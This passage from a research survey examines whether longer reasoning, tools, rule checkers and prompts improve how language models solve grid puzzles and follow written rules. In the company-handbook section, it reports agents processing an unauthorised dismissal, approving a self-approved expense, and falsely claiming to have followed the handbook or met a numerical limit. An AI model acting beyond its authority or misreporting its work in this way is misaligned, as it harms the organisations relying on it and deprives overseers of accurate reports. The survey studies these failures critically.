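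An error's total harm also depends on how often it occurs. If forgetting a rule lowers accuracy by 11 points and happens in 4 percent of traces, it lowers overall accuracy by less than half a point. Wrong branches, which lower accuracy by 11 to 21 points and occur in about a third of traces, would lower overall accuracy by roughly 4 to 7 points. Forgotten rules may be undercounted, though, because the judge could give each trace only three labels. A trace labeled for surrender, repetition and a wrong branch could not also be labeled for a forgotten rule.

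The larger the puzzle, the less often the model recovered from a wrong branch. On easy Bridges puzzles, the wrong opening made no difference. On medium ones it lowered accuracy from 82 to 43 percent, and on hard ones from 32 to 8 percent. The wrong opening replaced a correct one, but the correct one had probably helped little, since DeepSeek V3.2 solved 74 percent of Bridges puzzles without one in the main test.

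The effect of repeated reasoning was too small to distinguish from chance, but with 300 puzzles per condition, the test could easily have missed a real drop of about five points. The results only partly support the team's claim that added length alone does no harm. Repeating correct moves did not lower accuracy, but on Undead, a control with random material of the same length lowered it by 9 points, more than the repeated reasoning did.

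### Changing the input, the tools and the prompt

The most effective remedy was to rewrite each grid as integers separated by commas. The models had received the grids as plain text, in which one token may cover parts of two neighbouring cells, so rows of equal length can have different numbers of tokens. The new format keeps the tokens in line with the cells. With it, Gemini 3 Flash solved 86 percent of the hard Bridges puzzles, up from 22, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 74 percent, up from 40. Only the format had changed, so this is good evidence that the models had been misreading the grid. But the new format lowered scores on other puzzles. DeepSeek's fell from 44 to 18 percent on Undead, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 75 to 53 percent on Pattern.

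In another experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 worked on 50 hard Bridges puzzles in the original text format, with tools. An external program tracked the board and rejected illegal moves. Other tools could redraw the grid or report the remaining constraints, such as how many bridges each island still needed.

| Tools | Puzzles solved | Valid boards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Moves and redrawn grid | 26% | 96% |
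| Moves and bridge counts | 46% | 100% |
| Moves, bridge counts and redrawn grid | 42% | 100% |
| All tools | 50% | 100% |

The full set of tools raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while redrawing the grid lowered it, or made no difference once the model had all the other tools. These differences are small, since ten points is only five of the 50 puzzles. The change in valid boards was much larger, with the program nearly eliminating illegal ones, but the model still left half of the puzzles unsolved.

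Adding advice to the prompt did little to improve accuracy. The team tried nine additions, including worked examples and instructions to plan, to backtrack or to check the answer at the end. The best one raised accuracy on medium and hard Bridges puzzles from 60 to 61 percent. Eight of the nine lowered accuracy on the hard puzzles. Telling the model to count each island's bridges at the end and fix any mistakes lowered accuracy on those puzzles from 40 to 24 percent.

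The team concludes that the bottleneck is extracting constraints from the grid, not reasoning over them. For Bridges, the results with the integer format support the claim that extraction is a bottleneck. But it does not follow that reasoning isn't one, because the tools did more than read the grid. They listed the legal moves, worked out which islands were connected and flagged groups at risk of being cut off, which a person solving the puzzle would count as reasoning. Even with this information, DeepSeek V3.2 failed half of the hard puzzles. It probably still had difficulty choosing which bridge to try, which also fits the large effect of a wrong branch.

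If extraction were the only problem, the tools should have helped at least as much as the integer format, but they helped much less. The back-and-forth with the tools may itself have hurt performance. The Galaxies results are even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. The integer format raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the easy puzzles from 16 to 98 percent, but the model still solved none of the hard ones.

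### Judging a position and choosing the next step

One fault in a full solution often leads to another, which makes it hard to tell which skill a model lacks. *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests two skills separately. It uses positions partway through Sudoku, graph colouring, logic-grid puzzles and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

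In the state checking test, a model had to judge whether a position could still lead to a solution. This is harder than checking whether the position is legal, since a legal position may be a dead end. In the state transition test, the model had to give the next position, one step forward if a solution was still possible and one step back if not. This prompt included the correct judgement, so a mistake in checking could not cause a mistake in moving. Each test used 500 positions per puzzle, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers.

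| Puzzle | o1, checking | o1, transition | GPT-4o, checking | GPT-4o, transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 81.0 | 70.2 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| Graph colouring | 94.6 | 65.0 | 56.4 | 49.4 |
| Game of 24 | 97.4 | 86.6 | 82.6 | 23.0 |
| Logic grids | 88.8 | 77.6 | 52.4 | 10.0 |

On three of the four puzzles, GPT-4o did little better at state checking than the 50 percent expected from guessing. In Sudoku, it recognised only 6.4 percent of the dead ends. The reasoning model o1 was far better at both skills. Both models date from 2024, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

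Chen and colleagues report an "execution gap", meaning that most models checked positions better than they moved. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which helps much more with yes-or-no checks than with choosing moves. If o1 guessed whenever it didn't know, its 81 percent score for checking Sudoku positions means it knew the answer for 62 percent of them, which is less than its score for moving. The same correction also removes the gap on logic grids, but not on graph colouring (89 percent for checking against 65 for moving) or the Game of 24 (95 against 87).

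Backtracking was a clearer weakness. In Sudoku, most models were much better at choosing the next step from a solvable position than from a dead end, even though the prompt labeled it as one. This may be one reason an early wrong branch is so damaging.

The researchers read through o1's mistakes in state checking and found that the most common kind was misusing information it had been given. For example, o1 was given the clue that the chocolate piece, Joey's cake and the $125 cake were three different cakes, but it still priced Joey's cake at $125.

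The two tests also provided training data. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.4 percent on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, after training on this data and a set of mathematics problems, compared with 82.3 percent after training on the mathematics alone. This suggests that practice in checking and moving carries over to other reasoning, but GSM8K involves no moves, so the gain does not show that the model breaks fewer puzzle rules.

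### The shape of a failed trace

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) looked for where false statements first enter the reasoning. They used language models to split traces from the Tents puzzle into separate claims, such as that a certain cell holds a tent, and to link each claim to the earlier ones it followed from. A program then checked the claims against the clues and the solution.

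They also measured how focused each trace was. Imagine a quantity that starts out spread evenly over the claims that depend on no others, then flows along the links and divides equally wherever they branch. Its spread over all the claims has an entropy *H*, which is high when the flow is scattered widely. With |*V*| claims in the trace and |*C\**| claims needed to state the solution, the efficiency is

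η = (log|*V*| − *H*) / (log|*V*| − log|*C\**|)

A value near 1 means the reasoning is concentrated on a few claims, and a value near 0 means it is scattered over many. In 85 traces that solved their puzzle, efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer traces tended to have more checking around the solution relative to the claims that supported it.

Berdoz and colleagues then compared ten failed traces with 35 successful ones on grids of the same sizes. About two in ten checkable claims were false in the failed traces, compared with about one in ten in the successful traces. The failed traces also had their first false claim at roughly half the depth, contained about 50 percent more claims, and had less than half the efficiency.

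This fits early commitment, in which a model makes a mistake near the start and builds a wide, unfocused search on it. But ten failures on one puzzle is a very small sample. The program also skipped claims about the partly filled grid, so it could miss when a model loses track of the state. The links are less reliable than the claims. When the researchers checked 200 of the inferences by hand, 75.5 percent were fully correct.

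### Loops that never reach an answer

Some runs fail because the model never stops repeating itself. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) includes a trace from a model that had to give just one move in the Tower of Hanoi. The model made an error early on, then repeated itself, with remarks such as "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", until it ran out of tokens.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied such loops with 700 problems, including the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles and long calculations. They distinguish loops of digits, which occurred in every kind of model, from loops of statements, which occurred mostly in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 percent of the problems. Claude Opus 4.1 did so on 4.7 percent with thinking switched on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3 percent. The researchers chose tasks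 that provoke loops, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use. On problems from the 2025 AIME, neither Claude nor Gemini looped.

A loop of statements typically began when the model was stuck but did not stop. It wrote more and more sentences starting with words like "But" and "Wait", which at first rephrased the same ideas and then repeated word for word. After that, the model attended mainly to the most recent text, which was already repetitive, so further repetition became more likely. Sampling more randomly made loops less frequent but did not eliminate them.

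These results are compatible with the small effect of repetition in *TopoBench*. *TopoBench* inserted two rounds of repeated reasoning, after which the model could continue from the correct position. In a true loop, the model may use its whole token budget without answering, and a larger budget may only lengthen the loop.

Duan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict loops of statements. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 percent of them before the text began to repeat, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also flagged 24 to 34 percent of the runs that did not loop, so stopping every flagged run would cut off many that were going well.

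## Does more reasoning help models obey written instructions?

Outside puzzles, people state most rules in ordinary language, such as "use no commas" or "get written approval before dismissing anyone". Extra reasoning helps models obey some of these rules, mainly those that require counting or planning, but leads them to break others, mainly those about the exact form of the text. In models trained to reason, the two effects nearly cancel out on average.

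### How programs score written rules

Some written rules are as easy to check as a puzzle move. IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, and a short program checks each one. Researchers report either the share of constraints a model meets or, more strictly, the share of prompts on which it meets all of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page describes a similar test of 294 prompts that uses the stricter measure.

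Agents, which are models that act through software tools, need a different kind of check. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a company policy, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Its successor, τ²-bench, also tests written assertions and includes requests that the agent must refuse, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). These tests come closest to puzzles because they have a defined state, but checking only the final state can miss a forbidden step that did not affect it.

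Most written rules have no such state, and many are too vague for a program to check. Academic tone, for example, is a matter of judgement, so some tests use a language model as the judge, and that model can be wrong. Rules can also conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies cases where an agent's written procedure contradicts its stored record of the user's wishes and neither has priority. No answer is correct in these cases, so the study measures which source a model favours. A guarantee of obedience has no clear meaning here, unlike in a puzzle where every move is either legal or illegal.

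### Asking a model to think first

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on IFEval with and without an instruction to think through the constraints step by step before answering. Of the 13 models in their main table, 12 met fewer constraints when they reasoned first, and the average score across all 13 fell by 5.6 percentage points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost the most, falling from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, while Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct gained about three points. Every model also did worse with reasoning on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints depend on one another, though DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points.

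When models use the kind of reasoning they were trained to do, the drop is much smaller and could be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6 percent on IFEval without extended thinking and 90.2 percent with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

Faulty scoring may also have exaggerated the drop. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku had none, but the response was marked as a failure because its reasoning contained commas. Li and colleagues write that they graded only the answers, so this may be an isolated error. If the scoring program also checked the reasoning in other cases, it would have failed many answers that obeyed the rules.

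Li's team also read the affected answers by hand and found that reasoning often led models to plan the content carefully but neglect a simple rule. In other cases, models added something helpful that broke a rule, such as a translation in an answer that had to be in one language.

To explain these failures, they measured how much attention a model gives to the constraints while writing its answer. If *C* is the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and aⱼ(l, t) is the attention weight on token *j* in layer *l* at step *t*, the constraint attention is

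α(l, t) = (1/|C|) Σⱼ∈C aⱼ(l, t)

Attention to the instructions was usually lower after reasoning. That alone is weak evidence, because attention weights add up to 1 over the whole text, so adding reasoning tokens tends to leave less for every earlier token, whether or not this affects the answer. Attention also fell further where reasoning hurt than where it helped, which is more informative. But this is still only a correlation, and the plots come from two very small models.

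Li and colleagues tried four remedies:

- Worked examples in the prompt gave mixed results and lowered the scores of all four Llama models on IFEval by more than 20 points.
- A second pass, in which the model reviewed its own answer, raised most IFEval scores but lowered most ComplexBench scores.
- Letting the model decide whether to reason helped on ComplexBench, although models chose to reason too often.
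- A separate classifier, trained for each model to predict when reasoning would help, gave the most consistent gains.

These gains are relative to always reasoning. On IFEval, 10 of the 13 models scored higher without reasoning than with the classifier. The classifier's scores cover only half of the prompts, so small differences mean little, but the results give no sign that choosing when to reason beats never reasoning on this test. The second pass, however, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 92.1 percent, above its score without reasoning, so extra computation can improve compliance when the model uses it to review a finished answer.

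### Longer reasoning and the distance to the rule

Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning length and its effect on compliance. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, also from May 2025, Fu, Gu and colleagues concluded that longer reasoning makes compliance worse. Their test, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems with one to three added rules, such as answering in Chinese or ending with a fixed phrase. The best of the 23 models tested, Qwen3-14B, obeyed all the rules on 50.7 percent of the problems.

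In the three models whose reasoning length Fu's team examined, longer reasoning was associated with lower compliance. As with puzzles, this may only be because harder problems lead to both. Two further experiments changed the length directly, both on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first, the team added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints the model met.

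In the second, they trained the model further with different caps on response length. With a cap of about 1,000 tokens, the model obeyed all the rules on 19.0 percent of the problems and averaged 28.7 percent on mathematics tests. With a cap of about 8,000, it obeyed all the rules on 14.3 percent and averaged 39.8 percent on the tests. The difference in compliance is only 20 problems out of 420, and the rate did not fall steadily at the caps in between.

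Another of their experiments suggests that the distance between the rules and the answer matters more than the length of the reasoning. The team extended the reasoning with "Wait" and then repeated the rules just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's rate of full compliance rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, even though its reasoning was longer. However, the share of correct solutions fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. Repeating the rules also would not help a model that has lost track of a puzzle's state.

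Fu and colleagues describe a trade-off between intelligence and obedience, which is clearer when the same model gets more training than when different models are compared. Training Qwen2.5-7B on long reasoning chains raised its mathematics score from 13.6 to 23.1 percent but cut its full compliance from 16.0 to 7.9 percent. Across the 23 models they tested, however, those that solved more problems generally also obeyed more rules.

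### Rules about the reasoning itself

Users may also want to control the reasoning, for instance to keep it short or in a language they can read. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six such rules on 300 questions with six open-weight reasoning models. On average, the models obeyed the rule in their reasoning tokens 15.6 percent of the time. When they had to write out their reasoning in the visible response under the same rules, they complied 57.3 percent of the time. No model ever followed an instruction to reason in JSON, a structured data format, or in capital letters, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

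The models can evidently apply these rules better than they do in their reasoning. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, which rewards correct answers and largely ignores how the reasoning is written. Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points. The gain was especially large for word limits, partly because second attempts tended to be shorter anyway. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that followed the rules raised its compliance from 11 to 27 percent, while its accuracy fell from 77 to 73 percent.

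*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports a related failure, in which models keep reasoning despite instructions not to. Neither result shows that the models' answers break more rules.

### Which rules does reasoning help with?

The clearest evidence comes from *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which tested nine open-weight models on IFEval with thinking switched on and off, using the same weights and task prompts. All five Qwen3 models scored 0.6 to 3.5 points lower with thinking. Three of the four Hunyuan models scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher, and the fourth did not change.

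Although the average changes were small, between 10 and 24 percent of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Some of these switches may be noise, since the study didn't compare them with the switches caused by a trivial change to the prompt, but the type of rule made a consistent difference.

Thinking helped with rules about the whole answer, such as its word count or how often a certain letter appears. It hurt on rules that a single wrong token can break, such as using no commas, writing only in capitals or ending with an exact phrase. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the other family, Hunyuan, was the real test of the pattern. All four Hunyuan models showed it, with gains of 11 to 20 points on the first group and losses of 5 to 10 on the second.

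Reasoning probably helps with counting rules because a model can draft an answer, count the words and adjust the draft. A ban on commas needs no such preparation, but it has to hold at every token of the answer, so the chance of success falls as the answer gets longer, much as p^L does for puzzle moves. The data partly support this. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, reasoning lowered the Qwen3 models' scores on exact-form rules by about 2 points instead of 8.5, and still raised their scores on counting and planning rules by around 4.

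Another experiment copied internal activations from the prompt-reading stage of a run that obeyed a rule into a run that broke it. Of the exact-form failures, 52 percent were repaired by at least one such copy, compared with 31 percent of the others. This fits the idea that the gains on counting and planning depend on work done during reasoning, although the two groups contain different kinds of failure.

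The boundary between the groups is not firm. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning helped models with counting, such as using the letter *q* six times or exactly 15 capitalised words. But they found that it helped models put an answer in double quotation marks, a task on which the Qwen3 models got worse. In October 2026, *SyntaxBench* found similarly uneven effects on character-level tasks. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking in one of the test's settings, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way on the four tasks it had nearly mastered.

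Training can make reasoning more useful for rules that depend on one another. *ImpRIF* (2026) reports that models follow complex instructions better after training on the logical links between constraints. This is evidence that better reasoning helps, but it doesn't show that an unchanged model would improve by reasoning longer.

### Following a company handbook

A model following company policies must also find the rule that applies. Surge AI, a company that builds AI benchmarks, points out that τ-bench's policies are only three to five pages long and cover every task in a domain. Its researchers Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) made a harder test, *HANDBOOK.md*, with 65 office tasks that each have their own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agent works with files, email, chat and calendars, and 824 programmed criteria check what it did and what it should have left alone. A run passes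 only if it meets every criterion for its task. In one task, the agent has to schedule three exit interviews, and the calendar must end up with exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus those three.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort had the best score, 36.2 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Surge AI's later leaderboard with 52.3 percent. That leaderboard is undated but lists models from autumn 2026. The July leaderboard used the strict all-criteria score, and the later one presumably does too.

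Ten models in the July results ran at both their default effort and a higher setting. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

| Model | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 | 21.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
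| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Seven models improved, two stayed the same and one got worse. With 260 runs per setting, a two-point gain is about five runs, so any single result could be chance, but seven gains against one loss suggest a small real benefit. The comparison may also understate the value of reasoning, because the default settings may already include substantial reasoning. *Ares* (2026), whose tests include τ-bench, also treats constant low effort and constant high effort as rough lower and upper bounds on an agent's performance. Newer models have raised scores much more than higher effort has, since the best score in June 2026 was only 21.9 percent.

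Panavas and colleagues suggest that more effort helps when an agent has missed an inference, but not when it has failed to read something. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a patient's lab result without opening the file, and the result had expired the day before.

Their other cases show that models can also break a rule when they have the relevant facts. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who wasn't one of them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, searched for the required authorisation, found none and processed the dismissal anyway. Claude Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, found that a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense, but later in its reasoning it misidentified him as the finance controller and cleared the payment. This resembles losing track of a puzzle's state, because the model had the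 right rule but applied it to the wrong person.

In nearly every failed run, the agent reported at the end that it had followed the handbook. Higher effort does not reliably prevent such false reports. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked on a DNA-editing task with a numerical limit. At the highest effort, it reported that its result met the limit, but the result failed the checking program's test. The low-effort run passed.

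## How much comes from thinking longer, and how much from having moves checked?

A model may solve more puzzles because it reasons for longer, or because an outside program points out its mistakes. These are easy to confuse, since a model that receives corrections also writes more. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, March 2026), a benchmark, has the largest set of results on both. Each appears to help a lot, but the results can't establish exactly how much of the improvement comes from checking.

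### One answer, or many moves with a checker

Pencil puzzles are grid puzzles that people solve on paper. Sudoku is the best known. The benchmark has 300 of them, 15 of each of 20 kinds, drawn from a collection of 62,231. In Slitherlink, for example, the player draws a single closed loop along the edges of the cells, and a number in a cell shows how many of its four edges belong to the loop. A constraint solver confirmed that every puzzle has exactly one solution.

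Waugh tested 51 models from 11 providers. In direct mode, the model receives the rules, a solved example and the puzzle as text, and replies once with a full list of moves in the form of simulated mouse clicks. A program replays the moves on a fresh copy of the puzzle and counts the puzzle as solved only if the board ends up complete.

In interactive mode, the model has tools for making moves, seeing the resulting board, requesting a check, starting again and giving up. The check identifies the broken rule and its location, such as where a loop crosses itself. It runs only when the model requests it, and it doesn't block bad moves. It also doesn't detect a position that breaks no rule yet but can no longer be solved. If the model stops too early, the program replies that the puzzle is unfinished and prompts it to continue, for up to 5,000 moves.

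The median length of these runs was 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took more than 1,221 turns and 14 hours. Approximate Labs' release announcement, *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 214 tool calls and restarted the puzzle 62 times before solving it.

### GPT-5.2 at five levels of effort

Waugh ran GPT-5.2 in both modes at every setting from no reasoning to maximum effort.

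| Reasoning effort | Direct mode | Interactive mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 300 (0.33%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Low | 7 of 300 (2.3%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| Medium | 28 of 300 (9.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| High | 62 of 300 (20.7%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Maximum | 81 of 300 (27.0%) | 47 of 84 (56.0%) |

The direct-mode column is strong evidence for test-time scaling, because the model and the puzzles stayed the same and only the effort setting changed. Waugh correctly calls the change an 81-fold improvement, but that figure depends on the single puzzle that GPT-5.2 solved without reasoning. If it had solved three, the improvement would have been 27-fold.

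Effort also mattered in interactive mode. The first four rows of that column use the same 30 puzzles, and the score rises at each step, so longer reasoning evidently helps a model use a checker. The last row uses a larger set, so the jump from 36.7 to 56.0 percent mixes the effect of effort with that of a change of puzzles.

Comparing the two columns has the same problem. The 30 puzzles cover only four of the 20 kinds. Waugh picked these four partly because they led models to make real use of the tools. They don't seem unusually easy, since the best direct-mode scores for each kind in the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) average 35 percent both for the four and for all 20. But the particular puzzles chosen may still differ from the rest.

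At maximum effort, the two modes can be compared fairly on the same 84 puzzles, of which GPT-5.2 solved 20.2 percent in direct mode and 56.0 percent in interactive mode. The gain of 35.7 percentage points is larger than the 29 in the table because these 84 puzzles were harder for GPT-5.2 than the full set.

Models also solved some kinds of puzzle in interactive mode that they never solved in direct mode, however much they reasoned. According to The Aggregate Digest, 51 models made about 2,300 direct-mode attempts at Heyawake, Shakashaka and Sashigane puzzles without solving one. In interactive mode, models solved at least one puzzle of each kind.

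### Claude gains from checking where GPT-5.2 does not

Claude Opus 4.6 gives a different picture. Waugh ran it with and without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before an answer.

| Model | Direct mode | Interactive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.3% | 0% |
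| GPT-5.2, maximum effort | 27.0% | 56.0% |

For Claude, thinking longer and having its moves checked look like substitutes. Either one alone raises its score from almost zero to about 30 percent. Using both adds little: on the same 84 puzzles, checking raised its score with extended thinking only from 28.6 to 33.3 percent, or four more puzzles. Checking helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but only when the model was also reasoning.

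Waugh concludes that reasoning and checking are complementary, and that checking helps most when a model has no internal reasoning. The GPT-5.2 results support the first claim but contradict the second. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which also don't reason before answering, solved none of the 30 interactive puzzles either. Learning that two lines cross doesn't tell a model which one to remove, and these models apparently couldn't work it out.

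Models can also get better at using corrections without solving more puzzles in direct mode. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each solved 0.3 percent of the puzzles in direct mode. In interactive mode, Opus 4.5 solved 3.3 percent and Opus 4.6 solved 30.0 percent.

Even without extended thinking, Claude can reason by writing text between moves, and a run of many turns gives it many chances to do so. An average attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking cost 5 cents in direct mode and $10.89 in interactive mode. Its rise to 30.0 percent therefore can't be credited to the checker alone. Extra spending alone doesn't explain the rise either, since GPT-4o's interactive attempts cost an average of $55.57 each and all failed.

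Waugh also found that Claude Opus 4.6 in interactive mode solved 23.3 percent of puzzles at its "max" effort setting and 30.0 percent at its default. The difference is two puzzles out of 30, and the average cost was almost identical, so this is weak evidence that higher effort worsens performance.

### Lost runs and unequal budgets

Many runs ended in a timeout or another technical error, and the benchmark counts these as unsolved. In direct mode at maximum effort, GPT-5.2 returned no answer to 132 of the 300 puzzles (44 percent), according to the full results, though Waugh's discussion gives 35 percent. All the failures came after one to four hours, most between two and three, which suggests that the server cut off long requests.

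The time limit therefore removed the runs with the longest reasoning. At high effort, only three runs were lost. The score rose only from 20.7 to 27.0 percent at maximum effort, but this may reflect the server's limit more than the effect of longer reasoning. If every lost run had succeeded, the score at maximum effort would have been 71 percent. That is very unlikely, because the longest runs were probably on the hardest puzzles, but the true score could be well above 27 percent.

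Errors affected the Claude results even more. Of the 30 interactive runs without extended thinking, 20 ended in an error, nine solved the puzzle and one failed without an error. Nine successes in ten completed runs probably overstates the model's success rate. A version with a longer context window had no errors on the same 30 puzzles and solved 11, so most of the interrupted runs would probably have failed anyway. With extended thinking, errors ended 33 of Claude's 84 interactive runs, and there is no error-free set of runs to replace them. These errors could partly explain the small gain that made thinking and checking look like substitutes.

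Interactive mode also costs more. These are the average costs of one GPT-5.2 attempt.

| Reasoning effort | Direct mode | Interactive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.07 | $0.60 |
| Medium | $0.47 | $2.81 |
| High | $1.07 | $7.30 |
| Maximum | $3.76 | $9.74 |

GPT-5.2 solved 23.3 percent of puzzles at medium effort with the checker, at a cost of $2.81 per attempt. At maximum effort without the checker, it solved 27.0 percent at $3.76 per attempt. The two approaches did about equally well at roughly equal cost. The comparison is rough because the puzzles differ and because cost doesn't depend only on reasoning tokens, since the provider also charges for earlier turns that the model reads again in a long conversation.

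Interactive mode also helps in ways other than checking moves. The model sees the board after its clicks, so it can notice that it has been clicking one column too far to the left. In direct mode, the same misunderstanding ruins an answer even if the model has worked out the right solution. Interactive mode also allows unlimited restarts and doesn't let the model stop with a wrong board. Some of the 35.7-point gain probably comes from seeing the current board and making repeated attempts, rather than from learning which rule was broken.

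### How to separate the two

A cleaner experiment would run one model on the same puzzles, with the same total number of tokens, in two versions that differ only in the check. Both versions would include the same tools for making moves, seeing the board and starting again. In one, a request for a check would return the broken rule and its location. In the other, the tool would only acknowledge the request, and the model would have to decide when it had finished.

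Repeating this at several token budgets and effort levels would show how reasoning and checking interact. If the unchecked runs caught up once they had more tokens, most of the March gain would be due to the extra tokens. If they levelled off below the checked runs, the checker would be helping in a way that more reasoning could not. In another version, the checker could report only whether the finished board was right. Comparing this with the full check would show whether a model benefits from knowing where its error is or just from knowing that it should try again.

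The experiment would need more puzzles than Waugh's 30. If about three in ten puzzles were solved in only one of the two versions, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be nearly 30 percentage points with 30 puzzles and about 9 with all 300. *TopoBench* came closer to this design by adding tools in different combinations, but it used only 50 puzzles for that test.

### Repetitive solutions seem to be easier

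Waugh also asked what makes a pencil puzzle hard for a model. The number of moves in the solution explained only about 9 percent of the variation in solve rates, while how far a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves explained about 38 percent. A repetitive list, such as one that shades every other cell along a row, shrinks much more than a list of scattered cells. Waugh interprets this to mean that models can continue a pattern from partial progress but struggle when each step needs a new decision.

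This would fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on River Crossing puzzles that allow a repeating routine, but the direction of the effect is uncertain. Waugh defines the ratio as compressed size divided by original size, which makes it low for repetitive solutions, but then describes high-ratio solutions as repetitive. One of these statements must be backwards. The ratio also depends on length, since a longer list usually has more repetition to compress. The kind of puzzle matters too, since adding it to compressibility and grid size raised the explained share from about 42 to 62 percent.

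### From 56 to 97.6 percent

In March 2026, the best score in either mode was GPT-5.2's 56.0 percent, and 49 percent of the puzzles remained unsolved by any model. A November 2026 copy of the leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 97.6 percent and GPT-5.5 at 83.3 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates Claude Fable 5's release to 9 June 2026, so the best score rose by more than 40 percentage points within months.

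The leaderboard gives each model's best result in either mode, which can be misleading. For example, Waugh credits GPT-5.2 with solving 33.3 percent of Sudoku puzzles, but in direct mode it solved 20.0 percent, or three out of 15. The interactive set had only three puzzles of each newly added kind, including Sudoku, so the higher figure may represent a single solved puzzle.

Claude Fable 5's score of 97.6 percent suggests that it was tested in the interactive mode. The score matches 82 solved puzzles out of 84, the size of the larger interactive set, but no whole number out of 300 or 30. GPT-5.5's score could be 250 out of 300, 70 out of 84 or 25 out of 30, so its mode remains unclear.

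If Claude Fable 5 did solve 82 of 84 puzzles with the tools, a model that can have its work checked can now solve nearly all of them. The score doesn't measure performance in direct mode, so it can't be credited to longer reasoning alone. Some of the rise may also come from familiarity with the puzzles. Approximate Labs considered the risk of leaked answers low because puzzle fans share puzzles and not solutions, but *Pencil Puzzle Bench* itself comes with a solution to every puzzle and an environment for training models on them. Developers of later models could have used both.

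Even a perfect score would not be a guarantee, and two failures in 84 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 percent on similar puzzles. In direct mode at maximum effort, 87 of GPT-5.2's 168 answers were wrong, and a user without a rule checker could not have told them from the 81 correct ones. In interactive mode, a puzzle counts as solved only when the rule engine accepts the board, so a failure appears as an unsolved puzzle rather than a wrong answer. This was true both for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which solved nothing, and for the model that solved nearly everything.

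## Can sampling, voting or self-checking replace a rule checker?

Sampling, voting and self-checking can make wrong answers much rarer without a rule checker, but how well they work depends on the kind of errors the model makes. In one experiment, a small model made more than a million correct Tower of Hanoi moves in a row by voting on each move. In another, a reasoning model using similar voting never completed a 195-move Checker Jumping puzzle.

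### Having a right answer and picking it

Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 20 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one is right is 89 percent with 10 attempts and 99.6 percent with 25. But a user who can't tell which attempts are right and picks one at random still has only a 20 percent chance of getting a correct answer.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured this gap with GPT-4 on 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocks World, and a disguised Blocks World that gives the actions unrelated names, such as "succumb". They compared a single answer, the most common of 15 answers, and up to 15 attempts screened by a sound checker, a program that never accepts an answer that breaks the rules. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

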